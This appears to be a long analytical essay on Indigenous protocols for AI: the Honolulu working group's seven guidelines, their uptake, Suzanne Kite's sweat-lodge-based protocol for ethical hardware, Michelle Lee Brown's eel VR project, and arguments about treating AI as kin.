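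Developments since 2020 have supported the fear of data harvesting. Grist, an American environmental news site, describes AI systems trained on huge amounts of online data, much of it collected without the consent of the communities concerned. In July 2026 the Asia Indigenous Peoples Pact (AIPP, 2026) called on states, the United Nations and technology companies to obtain free, prior and informed consent before developing or applying AI. The guideline on data sovereignty directly addresses this danger.

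It does less about the growing sameness. A community could control every recording of its language, and its teenagers could still spend their evenings with a chatbot that works best in English. At New Zealand's national festival of Māori performing arts in 2025, the group Angitū performed a haka that included a part it had composed with ChatGPT and then refined. Its leader, Pere Wihongi, also warned about the dangers of AI, especially to children. The performers used the technology for their own purpose, as Whaanga hoped people would, but they had no say in how the model was trained. Keegan thinks that when language technologies learn and distribute an Indigenous language without Indigenous oversight, they displace the authority of the people who protected it.

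### How to read the list

The working group states that the order of the guidelines implies no hierarchy. This stops a company from following the cheap guidelines at the top and treating the rest as optional, but it also leaves designers with no rule for choosing between guidelines that conflict. For example, a community might want a large, capable system that needs more mined metal and more electricity. Accountability to that community would then conflict with the guideline on the extended stack.

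The "v.1" in the title is an invitation for particular nations to rewrite the text, but the working group sets out no procedure for amending it and names nobody to issue a second version. There could be many second versions, each with authority in one place, so a developer who claims to comply would have to specify which one.

The guidelines are also hard to treat as a substitute for work with a particular community, because five of the seven depend, wholly or partly, on decisions that only a community can make. A developer could follow the other two on its own, by examining its cultural assumptions and tracing the minerals it uses.

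### An invented river

In this invented case, a regional water agency wants a model that forecasts pollution and fish movements in a river, using sensors, satellite images and local fishers' observations. Two Indigenous communities live on the river. When someone drowns, the upstream community closes that stretch of water, and nobody may fish, enter or record there until the elders reopen it. The downstream community holds that anyone who learns of a danger in the water must tell everyone on the river at once.

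| Question | What the guidelines settle | What the communities decide |
|---|---|---|
| Who designs the model? | Both communities, together with the agency | Who speaks for each of them |
| Who controls the fishers' observations? | The community they come from | Whether to share them, with whom and for how long |
| What should the model represent? | Ties between people, fish and water, as well as chemistry | Which ties matter, and whether the river is itself a relative |
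| Whom does the system answer to? | The communities before the agency | Which orders it should follow |
| Does the making of the sensors count? | Yes, from mining to disposal | How much harm the benefit would justify |

The agency already has to act differently from a normal client. It cannot buy sensors and train a model before holding a consultation, and it cannot publish the fishers' observations as open data just because a grant requires it.

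Suppose a tank leaks at a mine above the closed stretch during the closure. Only the upstream sensors could give early warning, but the upstream protocol forbids recording there. If the readings belong to the upstream community, data sovereignty lets it keep the sensors off. But it is unclear whose they are, since the water will reach the downstream community by evening. The working group's proposed review of "ownership" might help, but not in time for a leak. Doing no harm does not decide the matter either, because children downstream could fall ill if the sensors stay off, and turning them on would harm the upstream community by breaching its mourning.

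The working group comes closest to offering a procedure when it remarks that some new protocols may work across many communities. The two communities could write a joint protocol before anyone installs a sensor. Its contents would depend on the purpose of the closure, which the agency's engineers could not have worked out from the data. If the closure stops people from profiting from the water while a family mourns, the elders might accept a device that raises an alarm and stores nothing. If it forbids any watching of the water, they would refuse the device, and the two communities might post someone below the closed stretch to test the water by hand.

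The communities might also fail to agree. Each can withdraw its own data and neither can compel the other, so in practice the upstream sensor data would be missing and the downstream forecast would be least accurate when people most needed it. The agency, which owns the servers and has the budget, would then be tempted to decide for both. The guidelines include no rule against building the model if the communities fail to agree. A legal duty, imposed by the state, to warn the public about pollution would probably override the closure anyway. The working group seems to have known about the gap, since one of the questions it left open was how to work together on shared values while supporting work that follows the values of particular communities.

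### Citation and use

The working group hoped that Indigenous communities might use the guidelines as a starting point for their own, and that non-Indigenous technologists and policymakers might use them to begin a conversation with a community. A citation of the guidelines does not show that anyone has used them in either way.

Scholars know the document. Sapignoli and Hudson call the 2019 workshops a key moment in the Indigenous AI movement and summarise the guidelines as "seven guiding principles". They also cite a systematic review in *Big Data & Society* by Perera and colleagues, who found 53 peer-reviewed publications on AI and Indigenous peoples from 2013 to 2023, only six of which were Indigenous-led. The publications dealt with preserving languages and knowledge, community-defined needs, bias and data governance, and Indigenous knowledge as a source for AI development. Only the last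 of these is the subject of the guidelines. The number of publications doesn't show how anyone built a system.

Two sympathetic papers have also given the guidelines an authority that the workshop participants disclaimed. The participants insisted that they did not speak for any community, yet Sapignoli and Hudson describe them as "representatives from fourteen communities". Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2024), in *Harnessing the Power of Artificial Intelligence to Vitalize Endangered Indigenous Languages*, refer to workshops with "Indigenous leaderships".

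Pinhanez and colleagues come closest to showing a large developer using the guidelines, since many of them work for IBM Research in Brazil and the others are at the University of São Paulo. They describe the position paper as a more specific guide for AI work than the general literature on research with Indigenous peoples. They then set out their own rules, called damage containment. Everyone who handles the language data learns the ethical issues. The team does not release the data or models publicly, even to other AI researchers. Because prototypes may produce offensive language, the team tests and deploys them only with the community's express authorisation. It also tells the community what data and models exist and what is wrong with them, and sets up protocols for controlling them.

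These rules overlap a good deal with the guidelines on accountability and data sovereignty, and the team's conduct also fits the one on locality. The Tenondé Porã community near São Paulo invited the researchers in 2023, and they ran weekly two-hour workshops at its high school, where students tried out writing tools for the Guarani Mbya language and discussed how to improve them. But the researchers give other sources for their principles, including the slogan "Nothing for us without us" from a UNESCO declaration, so their work would probably have looked much the same without the guidelines. They also remark that discussion of such ethical guidelines is still limited among AI researchers.

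Data sovereignty has spread much further than the other six ideas, but the working group had little to do with that. Sapignoli and Hudson trace the movement to a workshop in 2015, and the CARE principles (collective benefit, authority to control, responsibility, ethics) to another in Botswana in 2018, both before the working group met in Honolulu. A draft study by the United Nations' Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025), covers the effects of AI. In September 2026 an opinion piece in the United Nations' magazine (United Nations, 2026) gave two examples of data sovereignty in practice. One was a voice AI project led by members of First Nations communities at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. The other was the work of Formosan language communities with Mozilla's Common Voice, a public collection of recorded speech.

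The most direct successor outside the group's own circle is a communiqué on AI by the Global Indigenous Data Alliance. The alliance's notice for the meeting behind it, *GIDA IDSov and AI workshop*, traces the call for Indigenous protocols for AI to a 2025 conference and does not mention Honolulu. About 60 people met in Texcoco, Mexico, in February 2026 and spent the last day on the draft, according to *Global Indigenous Data Sovereignty and Artificial Intelligence gathering* (2026), a report by the Māori research centre Whakauae. They included people from Brazil, Guatemala, Nigeria and Thailand, so the gathering covered regions that the Honolulu workshops had missed. The University of Waikato's reading list *Indigenous AI* summarises a communiqué by the alliance, probably this one, as a call to protect Indigenous data rights through Indigenous leadership, transparency, safeguards and impact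 assessment. The content overlaps with two or three of the seven guidelines but apparently has no counterpart to the ethics of the extended stack or to the idea that AI systems have a place among a community's relations.

More local documents have appeared too, as the working group hoped, although they are linked to the guidelines mostly through people involved in both. Whaanga was on the Tikanga in Technology team that identified 21 elements of Māori knowledge and protocol for use in designing algorithms. A 2022 workshop with about 80 participants, many of them Māori, contributed to a separate set of principles on Māori control of algorithms and to a sheet of ten rules for developers. In Australia, Abdilla was one of many contributors to Barrowcliffe, Hutchinson and colleagues (2025), *Envisioning Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander AI Futures Communique*. According to Ham (2025), *Report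 calls for AI road map*, the communique calls for a coalition to make sure that AI empowers Indigenous Australians. In Canada, the chiefs of the Assembly of First Nations ordered a national strategy by December 2026 in their resolution *Support for a First Nations Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They also objected that Canada has few rules on AI and that the European AI treaty it signed ignores Indigenous rights.

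No AI developer or government appears to have adopted the seven guidelines. Australia's government uses its own eight principles, and IBM's researchers cite the position paper but follow their own rules. This evidence is limited, because a company could use the guidelines privately and the working group created no register or certificate. Still, a large developer could easily announce a commitment and improve its reputation by doing so, so the lack of announcements probably suggests that large developers have not adopted them.

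### The charge of vagueness

Sanderson and colleagues describe a wide gap between high-level AI principles and techniques that engineers can use, and mention a review that had counted 84 documents of principles and guidelines. The seven guidelines seem open to the same criticism, because a programmer told to understand, support and encode the relationships between humans and non-humans would not know how to start.

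The working group replies that the detail has to come from the protocol of the community concerned, not from a general document. A more exact list would have had to apply one people's rules to everyone else. In the river case, for example, no precise rule about closures could have suited both communities. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, which published the CARE principles, has come to much the same view. Its *CARE Directs Us Home* (2025), which appeared six years after the principles, called on institutions to give priority to the standards that Indigenous communities set themselves. One example, from the Andes, is the framework in Flores et al. (2026), which is meant to turn data sovereignty into a working standard for the Kara-Kichwa people in both statistics and research.

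The reply is convincing for locality, governance and data sovereignty, where the missing detail is local, but less so for the extended stack. A developer won't learn from any community's protocol which cobalt supplier to use or how to get energy figures from a cloud company, and the working group could have made that guideline more precise without overruling anyone.

It also does nothing about developers who don't want to comply. Macquarie University's *Relational Futures* (2026) calls for enforceable standards and formal decision-making roles for Indigenous people, and AIPP urged the UN expert body to issue specific guidance on AI. One risk of enforcement is that regulators might end up deciding what counts as proper protocol. A law could avoid this by requiring developers to reach an agreement with the community and leaving the terms to the two parties, much as contract law does.

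Someone still has to write each local protocol. A company that works with ten communities might need ten agreements, and each community would have to find its own engineers, lawyers and elders with time to spare. The working group asked how communities could build that capacity but had no answer. AIPP wants secure funding for Indigenous-led AI infrastructure and training. Without such money, communities that already have technical staff, as Te Hiku Media does, will probably be the first to write these protocols.

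## Obligations to animals, land and materials

Kite had already written one such local protocol when the position paper appeared. *How to Build Anything Ethically* (Kite, 2020) matches each stage of building a Lakota sweat lodge with a stage of building a computer. A sweat lodge is a small dome of willow poles under hides or other covers, where people pray and purify themselves in the steam from heated stones. Kite's cousin Corey Stover, her aunt Melita Stover Janis and the Anishinaabe artist Benesiinaabandan contributed to the protocol. Kite concentrates on hardware because she thinks nobody can make AI ethically until they make its physical parts ethically.

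*Good Way* is the Lakota expression for doing something by ethical protocol while considering the next seven generations. Kite writes that builders who complete every step of the protocol for the lodge can be sure they built it in a Good Way. The standard concerns how the builder did the work and treated everyone it affected, so one of two identical laptops could meet it while the other failed. Kite draws on her own family's teachings. She asks readers to consider at what point they begin to respect things outside themselves, without asking them to think of a computer as sacred.

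### From willow poles to a motherboard

A Lakota person first apprentices as a Fire Keeper, tending the fire that heats the stones at a lodge somebody else is building. Kite's grandfather learned from an older medicine man, and people start their own practice only after a vision in which spirits call them to it. For computer builders, Kite proposes study and consultation with a committee of knowledge keepers who understand computation, ethics and mining. This requirement is much weaker, because an engineer could consult the committee without ever having seen a mine, while a Fire Keeper has spent a long time doing the work.

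Next, the builder identifies a need. People build a lodge because a family or community needs purification, prayer or medicine. Kite says the computer is needed to house an AI program in an object made in a Good Way, but this does not explain why anybody wants the program.

The builder then identifies the stakeholders. The lodge has room for stone spirits, plant, animal and human peoples, and other spirits, known and unknown. For a computer Kite lists:

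- the communities where the raw materials originate
- the raw materials themselves
- the environment around them
- the communities affected by transport, and by the building of vehicles for it
- the communities with the knowledge to build the device
- the communities who build it
- the communities who will use it or feel the effects of its use
- its creators

Kite contrasts such a list with a technology company's, which consists of the board, shareholders, employees and consumers. Her list includes the ore and its surroundings in their own right, not just as the property of the people who live near them.

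A lodge builder gives something valuable in exchange for each material. Whoever cuts the sixteen willows offers tobacco, or a piece of hair if they have no tobacco, and makes the same offering when fetching water. It matters how the hunter killed and skinned the buffalo whose hide covers the lodge. Kite writes that Lakota exchanges range from reciprocity through extreme generosity to bribery, and that all are signs of a continuing relationship. A purchase normally ends the relationship once the buyer has paid. For mined materials, her equivalent of these offerings is transparency, regulation, and research into computers that use no new material and eventually need no mining.

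The middle stages contain less advice for an engineer. Lodge builders pray each time they cross two poles and tie them with coloured cloth, and the poles form an eight-pointed star at the top, where Janis says the spirits come in. Kite suggests that a circuit's layout could have a meaning as well as a function, and that its makers could offer tobacco as they work. She compares the Fire Keeper's preparations with arranging the processor and memory, and the singers who wake the spirits of the stones with a programmer starting a program. She also compares the songs with algorithms, and water turning to steam with current turning into information. Apart from the layout, none of these ideas requires an engineer to build a different machine.

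In one of the final stages, after making an object that has a spirit, people hold a feast in the spirit's honour, with dried meat and chokecherry juice. The makers of a computer should likewise name it, announce it to all its stakeholders, and explain what they have built and why. When a lodge has served its purpose, people reuse its materials, burn them or return them to the earth. Kite wants computers that people can repair, recycle and reuse, and she holds a device's creators responsible for its effects even after its working life ends.

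### Eleven questions for one battery

Building the device is one of several "protocol streams" that Kite says combine into a complete AI system. In text accompanying an illustration by Noe, she says there are eight streams but lists seven: how people collect the data, build the device, compensate the beings it uses or affects, use the system, build the software architecture, build the coding language, and govern the whole system. Training the model, an obvious candidate for the eighth, is not on the list. The exact number matters little because Kite regards the streams as starting points that could multiply.

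Each stream has eleven steps, and each step has a question, so eight streams would produce 88 questions for a single AI system. Kite admits that the work can be overwhelming, and she does not follow any single component through all eleven steps. The table follows the lithium in a phone battery through them, using an invented but ordinary case. A company pumps brine from under a desert salt flat into ponds, where the sun evaporates the water. Herders depend on springs in the same basin, and birds feed in its lagoons.

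| Step | Kite's question, shortened | An answer for the lithium |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Who are the elders and knowledge keepers? | Herders who know the springs, together with people who understand brine and mining |
| Stakeholders | Which humans and non-humans, past, present and future, does this affect? | Herders, mine and refinery workers, birds, the lagoons, the lithium, and whoever needs the water later |
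| Raw material | What does the process need? | Brine, fresh water, chemicals, fuel and land for the ponds |
| Compensation | What do stakeholders receive, and how does it affect them? | Wages, payments the herders have agreed to, and repair of the lagoons |
| Construction | Which methods are ethical? | Pumping slowly enough for the springs to keep flowing |
| Internal components | How should the parts be ready for use? | Refining that doesn't poison workers or neighbours |
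| Running | How can people carry this out ethically? | A local body with the power to stop the pumps |
| Transforming | What changes? | Brine becomes a battery, and wet ground may become dry |
| Welcoming | How can the makers be open with those affected? | A public record of where the lithium came from and how much water it cost |
| Life cycle | How can use continue ethically? | A battery that lasts and that the owner can replace |
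| Death cycle | How can it end ethically? | Recovery of the lithium, and closure of the ponds |

The company owes its workers fair wages, which Kite calls a place to start with human kin. It owes it to non-human kin, here the birds and the lagoons, to restore the land to health. Kite also wants money to go to research on alternatives and to managing the damage that mining is already doing. One payment can't replace another, since good wages don't refill a lagoon. Her compensation question also covers how a payment affects those who receive it, which ordinary purchasing leaves out. For example, herding may die out if the mine hires every young herder, even at fair wages.

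It is harder to see how anyone could compensate the lithium. Kite counts raw materials as stakeholders, but wages and restored lagoons don't benefit material that has been shipped to a factory. The protocol's last steps suggest an answer, which is to use the material for a long time and then recover it. That would be a reason to make batteries last even if new lithium were cheap and the mine harmed nobody.

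Kite makes the creators of an object responsible for its effects, but a battery has several creators, including the mine, the refinery, the cell factory and the phone company. She doesn't say how they should share that responsibility, so each could tell the herders to go to another. The phone company is probably the best one to hold responsible, because it chooses its suppliers.

The other gap is that none of the eleven questions covers need, though the lodge protocol includes a stage for it. This matters because the strongest response to a harmful mine may be to do without the product. Brown, Whaanga and Lewis (2023), in *Relation-Oriented AI*, write that materials such as silicon, aluminium and yttrium shape people's protocols for when to engage with AI systems and when to abstain from them. People can't decide to abstain without asking what the system is for. Herders who would accept some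 pumping for the batteries in hospital equipment might refuse it for a doorbell that recognises visitors.

### Caring for eels

In *Wriggling Through Muddy Waters*, Brown (2020) starts from the relations between eels and her own people, the Euskaldunak, or Basques, which go back well over a thousand years. *Txitxardin* is their old name for young European eels. When large national and international markets developed for them, the name changed to *angula*, because *txitxardin* seemed too difficult for customers to pronounce. Brown sees the new name as one of many breaks in the relationship that happened between the late nineteenth century and the middle of the twentieth, as people turned to profit and overfishing.

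Brown wants people to care for eels actively, not just "consider" them. She objects to a *National Geographic* article on extinction that showed one eel alone against a black background, and reading it made her weep. Eels, she writes, are always moving through land, sea and fresh water among other beings, and for her people they are family. The difference seems to be roughly that people who consider eels weigh them against other interests and may decide for those interests without having failed at anything, whereas people who care for eels have to do things for them at particular times and places. Care also concerns particular eels. Brown writes about one lineage and one way of tending it, from the coast of Lapurdi in the French Basque Country, and would include other communities' eels only with their permission.

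Her original design was a biotechnological AI in the body of an eel. Nobody has the technology to build it, and during the second workshop she decided to house the AI in virtual reality instead. In *Eel Elder VR* the player starts in deep, murky water and may meet an old eel, which is also the AI. The eel gives a short teaching if the place, season and phase of the moon are right. At the wrong time, singing may lure it close, but it won't teach. If an experienced player raises an arm to force the lesson, the eel shakes its head, clicks goodbye and leaves. If a player quits without the proper ending, the eel may not appear next time, and the player then has to rebuild the relationship. It speaks only Euskara, the Basque language, so players have to remember the words and look them up elsewhere.

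This could teach a player that wanting knowledge doesn't entitle anyone to it, which a leaflet on eel conservation would hardly convey. But the eel in the headset can refuse only what Brown thinks an eel would refuse. The design she describes also needs little AI, because a calendar, a location and a random choice from a fixed set of teachings would be enough for most of it, although she wants the system to learn the finer points of when to stay silent.

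It is less clear what living eels would gain. They need less fishing and a healthier habitat, and the game can help with that only if players behave differently afterwards, which nobody seems to have tested. Brown hopes that eels could have digital "afterlives" if they die out. Some participants objected to the holographic aunties because a good copy might make people care less about the original, and the same objection could be made here. Brown's essay also does not discuss the headset. Kite's questions apply to it too, since it has a battery and chips. Indigenous Futures' *Michelle Lee Brown*, a later biographical note, describes a VR project on water, eels and relationality as still in progress.

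### Learning what one owes a river or a stone

Both essays assume that people can find out what they owe to non-human beings. Part of that knowledge comes from watching what grows back. Stover says people shouldn't take what the earth can't replace in a reasonable time, and should sometimes look elsewhere rather than wipe out a whole family of willows. A botanist could check this advice. Much of what people owe a river can also be measured, such as enough water in the dry season, a clear passage for fish and no poison.

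Other knowledge is inherited. Kite (2023), in *Postmodernism Is Not Permission*, an essay for the Native-led arts organisation Forge Project, credits her understanding to her grandfather, great-aunt, aunt and cousin. She borrows the term "contextualist ethics" from the theorist Jim Cheney. On this view, ethics grows out of a place, its history and the stories people tell about it, and people then build protocols from that ethics. Someone would therefore have to learn what they owe a particular river from people who have lived beside it, because they could not deduce it from a general principle.

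Kite's remaining source is communication with the being itself, which Kite means literally. Lewis and colleagues had earlier described protocols and languages as the means of dialogue with non-human kin. Janis says that a special stone spends its whole life looking for its person, and Kite's grandfather says that every stone he has is teaching him something or already has. In Sound American's *My Ears Were Ready To Hear That Thing*, Kite describes Lakota listening as a bodily practice that works through the spirit as well as the ears.

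An outsider cannot check what a stone communicated, only whether the listener has trained for years, has the elders' trust, and profits from the answer. The Fire Keeper's long apprenticeship is probably part of this check. But two well-trained listeners could still disagree, and Kite offers no procedure for that case. She writes that Lakota knowledge isn't static and that people must keep making and revising their decisions.

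Anyone who speaks for others can be mistaken or self-interested, including parents speaking for infants and ecologists speaking for wetlands. But an infant cries or fails to gain weight, and a wetland dries out, so there can be evidence that the parent or ecologist is wrong. A stone produces no such evidence, at least none that outsiders can see, so the case for trusting a community about its river is much stronger than the case for accepting a particular report about a stone. This may matter less in practice than it seems, because most of what Kite asks for the stones, such as less mining, less waste and longer use, would also help the river.

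### A standard that nobody can meet yet

No manufacturer sells a computer made without newly mined material. Kite admits that some of her ideas are not currently possible, others depend on investment in research, and others would need a radical change in how technology companies operate. She therefore asks for transparency, regulation and research now, and treats a computer made without mining as an aim. She also holds that AI cannot be ethical until its components are. By that standard no existing AI system is ethical, including the ones in her own art, and she seems to accept this. In *Everything I Say Is True*, a performance script that she annotated for the Serpentine Galleries in London, she says that nobody has built an Indigenous AI yet.

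Kite has continued to work with machine learning, though some readers might conclude that people should stop building AI. The Vera List Center's catalogue *Kite* describes a year-long project on protocols for making AI art ethically. The materials list for a sculpture she made with Devin Ronneberg includes song and power alongside gold, copper, silicon and fibreglass, according to ArtReview's *Kite* (2025). The magazine also reports that her work lets her pass research funds to Lakota elders and knowledge holders. She thus partly answers the questions about materials and compensation, but mining continues as before.

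Her tradition gives a reason to continue despite the harm, but doesn't excuse it. In the 2023 essay she quotes the scholar Kim TallBear as saying that Dakota people know they are eating their relatives and that nobody can live without killing. On this view, taking from kin is a normal part of life and creates a debt. The sweat lodge uses fresh willow and hide, but willow grows back and the lodge's remains go harmlessly into the ground, whereas refining ore for a battery leaves toxic waste. A builder who cannot avoid new lithium today is still obliged to repair the harm.

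A company could use the debt to justify mining now by promising to repay it later. Kite has seen a small version of this. She exhibited a badly stuffed deer, bought on eBay, to show the horror of what had happened to the animal. A non-Indigenous artist then used the work to justify an installation in Tulsa containing three stuffed birds, two of them long-eared owls. Kite took responsibility for this and wrote that she was considering how to get the hides for her own work from Indigenous hunters.

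Kite was still working on it in March 2026, when the Hudson Valley magazine Chronogram visited an open house at her research centre at Bard College. Visitors scraped a deer hide donated by her neighbour, a bow hunter. She hoped to get the next one from hunters of the Stockbridge-Munsee Community, whose homeland included the surrounding valley. If it takes this long to work out a supply chain for one deer hide, it will take much longer for a battery with dozens of suppliers. Three business students at the centre were trying to calculate the environmental costs of AI and data storage, which is difficult. Kite said of an ethical computing system that "we're just at the beginning now".

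She also complained that critics blame Indigenous people for using new technology and then hold them to a higher ethical standard than anyone else. The complaint is fair, but it doesn't settle whether the standard is right. A sensible interim test would be whether each generation of devices uses less new material than the last and whether its makers have repaired the damage caused by the previous one. A company can fail this test, whereas it can always claim to be making progress towards a distant aim.

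### Without the Lakota belief

Kite's two essays differ on how much a reader has to believe. In 2020 she didn't ask anyone to regard a computer as sacred. In 2023 she wrote that closeness to land, waters and all beings first requires an ontology that includes them all, and that granting that matter might have agency is not enough. The two are compatible if closeness requires more of a person than duty does, since someone could pay fair wages and clean up a mine without feeling kinship with the ore.

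Beliefs about who or what matters imply different obligations when a mine closes in a desert where nobody will ever live nearby or need the water. People who think only humans matter have little reason to restore the ground. Those who also count animals have a reason if birds or lizards live there. On Kite's account, the company would owe something even if there were only rock, because the materials and their surroundings are themselves stakeholders.

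Most real mines have people and wildlife nearby, so people with different beliefs can agree on nearly everything a company should do first, including keeping honest records, paying workers decently, restoring land and making devices that owners can repair. Lakota belief adds prayers, a claim held by the stone itself and a reason to continue repairs when no person or animal will benefit.

Later readers have mostly taken up the part of the protocol that anyone can share. *AI and relationships*, a post on a University of British Columbia blog, interprets the protocol as a set of duties to workers, to the land and to the device at the end of its life. Steen (2025), in *Digital technology for people*, uses the sweat lodge as one of four examples from non-Western and Indigenous cultures that designers can learn from. *What's the Art in Artificial Intelligence?*, a teaching page on a City University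 of New York platform, is based on a talk Kite gave in November 2023. The page asks students to write down her eleven questions and apply them to AI or anything else people make. Kite herself has put the idea in secular terms, telling the Canadian art magazine BlackFlash that it is essential to understand who a technology is for, what its materials are and how its methods can include reciprocity.

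These responses are friendly, but no manufacturer appears to have built a device by the protocol. The secular version is also easier to comply with on paper, because a company could answer all eleven questions in a report and carry on as before. The person who cuts willows for a lodge, by contrast, has to give tobacco or their own hair before taking anything. A secular protocol would need some equivalent, such as the phone company setting aside money for the lagoons before it buys the first battery.

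## Whether AI itself is a relation

Kite's protocol covers what people owe to the stones, workers and land behind a computer, but it doesn't settle whether they owe anything to the AI that runs on it. She had taken up that question two years earlier with Lewis, Arista and Pechawis in *Making Kin with the Machines*, the 2018 essay that helped to start the workshops. They proposed widening the circle of relationships to include a new sort of non-human kin, from the background programs on a network to robot dogs and AI systems. Between a shared opening and ending, Arista, Pechawis and Kite each wrote a part from their own tradition (Hawaiian, Plains Cree and Lakota, respectively).

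### From taro to talking machines

All three assume that people already have non-human relatives, such as the taro plant that Hawaiians regard as an elder brother. They can therefore skip the question of whether anything non-human could count at all, where many debates about the status of machines get stuck. They only have to show that nothing about a machine disqualifies it.

Arista adds that the duties are mutual. Hāloa, the elder brother, feeds the generations after him, and they owe him care and respect. She coins the word *ʻĀIna*, a pun on *ʻāina* (land), to suggest that people should treat AI as they treat whatever nourishes them. She judges a relationship by whether it is *pono*, meaning correct, balanced and beneficial, and she looks at how *mana* (power, life force or prestige) passes between the parties. If developers imagine AI as a tool or a slave, the mana and the wealth go to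 them alone. Arista thinks this upsets relations among people too, and threatens the earth. That criticism would hold even if AI were not a relative, because an arrangement that benefits only one party is unbalanced.

Her own teaching suggests how people might raise such a relative. In 2015 she began posting a word a day to a Facebook group, to give the public a fuller idea of *aloha* than the tourist industry's "love, hello and goodbye". She imagined that she was training a virtual audience. Definitions didn't give enough context, so she added songs, chants and hula, and she asked readers to correct her mistakes. In Hawaiian practice teaching and learning go in both directions, and she thinks people could learn from AI as well as teach it.

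Pechawis's premise is that a thing's standing doesn't depend on whether it is biologically alive. Cree speakers class a record player as animate, but a record, a radio and a television as inanimate. Neither class ranks above the other, and everything in both has a place in *wahkohtowin*, the circle of kinship. Pechawis asked Keith Goulet, a Cree knowledge keeper, whether Cree people would accept AIs into that circle. Goulet replied that the form of address for a younger AI would be *nisîmis*, "my younger brother or sister", and for an older one might be *nimis*, "my older sister". He would accept an AI as kin himself, "but with a proviso", and he pointed out that he would treat a baby giraffe and his baby grandchild differently.

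If kinship comes in degrees, a family could accept an AI as kin without giving it anything like what a grandchild gets. Some people who resist the idea probably assume that all kin must have the same claims.

Kite bases a being's standing on Lakota cosmology, in which a powerful entity, Tákuškaŋškaŋ, gives breath and spirit, and the spirits come from the stars. People can see the spirits in other beings, draw them out and even bribe them, but they can't create them. On this view, a machine can't wake itself up and an engineer can't give it life, as happens in science fiction. Kite asks whether machines may already contain spirits that an outside force gave them. An engineer couldn't rule out machine kin on the ground that people built the machine and know what is in it, because on the Lakota account builders never supply the spirit. This doesn't show that any particular machine has a spirit,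 and Kite doesn't claim that it does. She says she is not arguing about which entities qualify, since a Lakota ontology makes the question irrelevant.

The last premise, which also underlies the essay's case against human-centred ethics, is that how people treat made things shapes how they treat everyone else. Kite writes that "no entity can escape enslavement" under an ontology that can enslave even one object. The shared ending adds that treating the human-like as slaves debases every relationship, including the supposed master's own. This is the only premise that gives someone outside the three traditions a reason to change their behaviour, but it is the weakest. Slaveholders had to deny the humanity they saw every day in the people they enslaved, whereas someone who runs a dishwasher has no humanity to deny. The premise is more plausible for machines that hold conversations, because a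 person who barks orders at something that answers like a human is at least practising a way of treating people. Whether the practice carries over to waiters and children is an empirical question.

Kite also quotes Deloria: "Any damn fool can treat a living thing as if it were a machine". The insult makes sense only if machines are the one kind of thing that people may properly command by force. Deloria was defending animals and land, but Kite uses his sentence to argue on behalf of machines, which requires dropping his contrast between living things and machines.

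The three parts also reach different conclusions. Pechawis says that in his Cree understanding, these machines are kin. Arista asks what mana people might accord AI but doesn't answer, and Kite sets aside the question of who qualifies as a relation. Together, the premises better support allowing kinship with AI than requiring it. A community whose kinship already includes taro, stones and some record players has no obvious reason to exclude AI in principle, but it could still decide that it doesn't want the relationship.

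### Doubts at dinner and in Honolulu

In early 2018 Pechawis and his wife gave a dinner for friends, most of them Native and from several nations, and he raised the idea of accepting AIs as kin. Most of the guests opposed it, some with a vehemence that surprised him. He acknowledges that many Cree people would flatly refuse to do so. He also asks, without being able to answer, whether an AI that became aware of itself would automatically have a spirit, and whether AIs would share the human spirit world or have their own.

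The Indigenous Protocol and Artificial Intelligence Working Group was also undecided, although one of its guidelines obscures this. The introduction to the position paper leaves open whether AI systems belong in the circle, but the second page of the design guidelines includes them and leaves each community to decide only their place and status. A community that wanted to exclude AI would have to rewrite the guideline, which the group invites it to do, or interpret "place" to include having no place.

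The notes from the first workshop are more candid. "AI doesn't have to be a person", according to one of them, and others describe AI as a medium comparable to painting, sculpture or dance, which nobody would have to thank. Another writer thought it wasn't enough for a virtual relative to look like a loved one, and wanted to know how to model a relationship that is "not servant-like". The fear that elders might end up talking only to machines comes from a note that begins with the danger of treating AI "like a system", which may dehumanise people. Its writer ends by calling for some way to reconcile this worry with reverence for the non-human, and seems to have seen a difficulty in their own position. People who revere stones and rivers can't dismiss a machine as poor company merely because it isn't human. They need some other reason, such as what elders lose when their grandchildren stop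 visiting.

Kekuhi Kealiʻikanakaʻoleohaililani, who led the chanting on the second morning, described AI in a way that fits neither camp. She sees the machine as both rock and human, because it contains minerals and something of its maker, including the maker's faults. "The fact is that some of you is in it," she told the workshop. "And some of it is in you." She places responsibility in the relationship and thinks builders should begin by looking at what they put into the machine.

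### A helper, a diet, three companions and a bag

The model with the widest support in Honolulu was the *skabe*, the Anishinaabe helper at ceremonies, which gave one of the five themes its name. The working group places it between the films *Blade Runner*, where artificial people are slaves, and *Terminator*, where machines try to rule. A skabe might do the same chores as a servant, but the community respects the skabe, can see the work being done and owes something in return. A software assistant on this model would presumably work for a whole gathering rather than one customer. It would stay in the background without hiding, and the people it helped would be responsible for its upkeep.

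But unlike a human skabe, an AI can't have a life outside the ceremony or decline the job unless somebody designs it to. A relative whose only role in the family is to be useful is uncomfortably close to the slave the group wanted to avoid. The position paper's closest example of a machine that can refuse is Brown's virtual eel, which won't teach in the wrong season.

In *Gifts of Dentalium and Fire*, Cordes asks what an AI might need. She wrote the paper during the Coquille Nation's celebration in June 2019, thirty years after an Act of Congress restored the tribe, which the United States had dissolved in 1954. She explains that in her nation, trust and care consist of actions such as looking after old people, educating children and holding potlatches, gift-giving gatherings that serve as a banking system and a way to form relationships. She therefore begins with money. A community could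 run its own digital currency on a blockchain and send a percentage of every purchase to a common fund. An AI would help decide which programs to fund, and the blockchain would record each decision so that members could trace it. Cordes also suggests that an AI could assess borrowers by family lineage or volunteer hours, as a remedy for biased credit scores. She doesn't consider that a lineage score might shut out members with weaker family ties.

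In return, Cordes argues, people should care for the AI, which needs security, a comfortable temperature, some capacity for fulfilment and a healthy "data diet". A lending system should get applicants' financial data, for example, but not their race, weight or height, which it would process as junk and turn into biased loans. Its stewards should also pay the people who created the data. This is sound advice, but nearly all of it protects the borrowers, so even an engineer who thought AI had no needs would have reason to follow it. Fulfilment is the exception, and she doesn't explain how anyone would recognise it in a machine.

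She and Noe also designed an offering for AIs, a necklace of dentalium, the tusk-shaped shells that her people traditionally used as currency. Each shell in the design contains a simulated fluid through which an AI could release its "stories/data/dreams". Cordes admits that this gift follows human protocols. She is also wary of what people might be welcoming. Her essay opens with a legend of the Pacific Northwest coast in which animals carried fire, bit by bit, into a cold, dark world, blackening their noses and hooves. The fire kept everyone warm but later spread disease.

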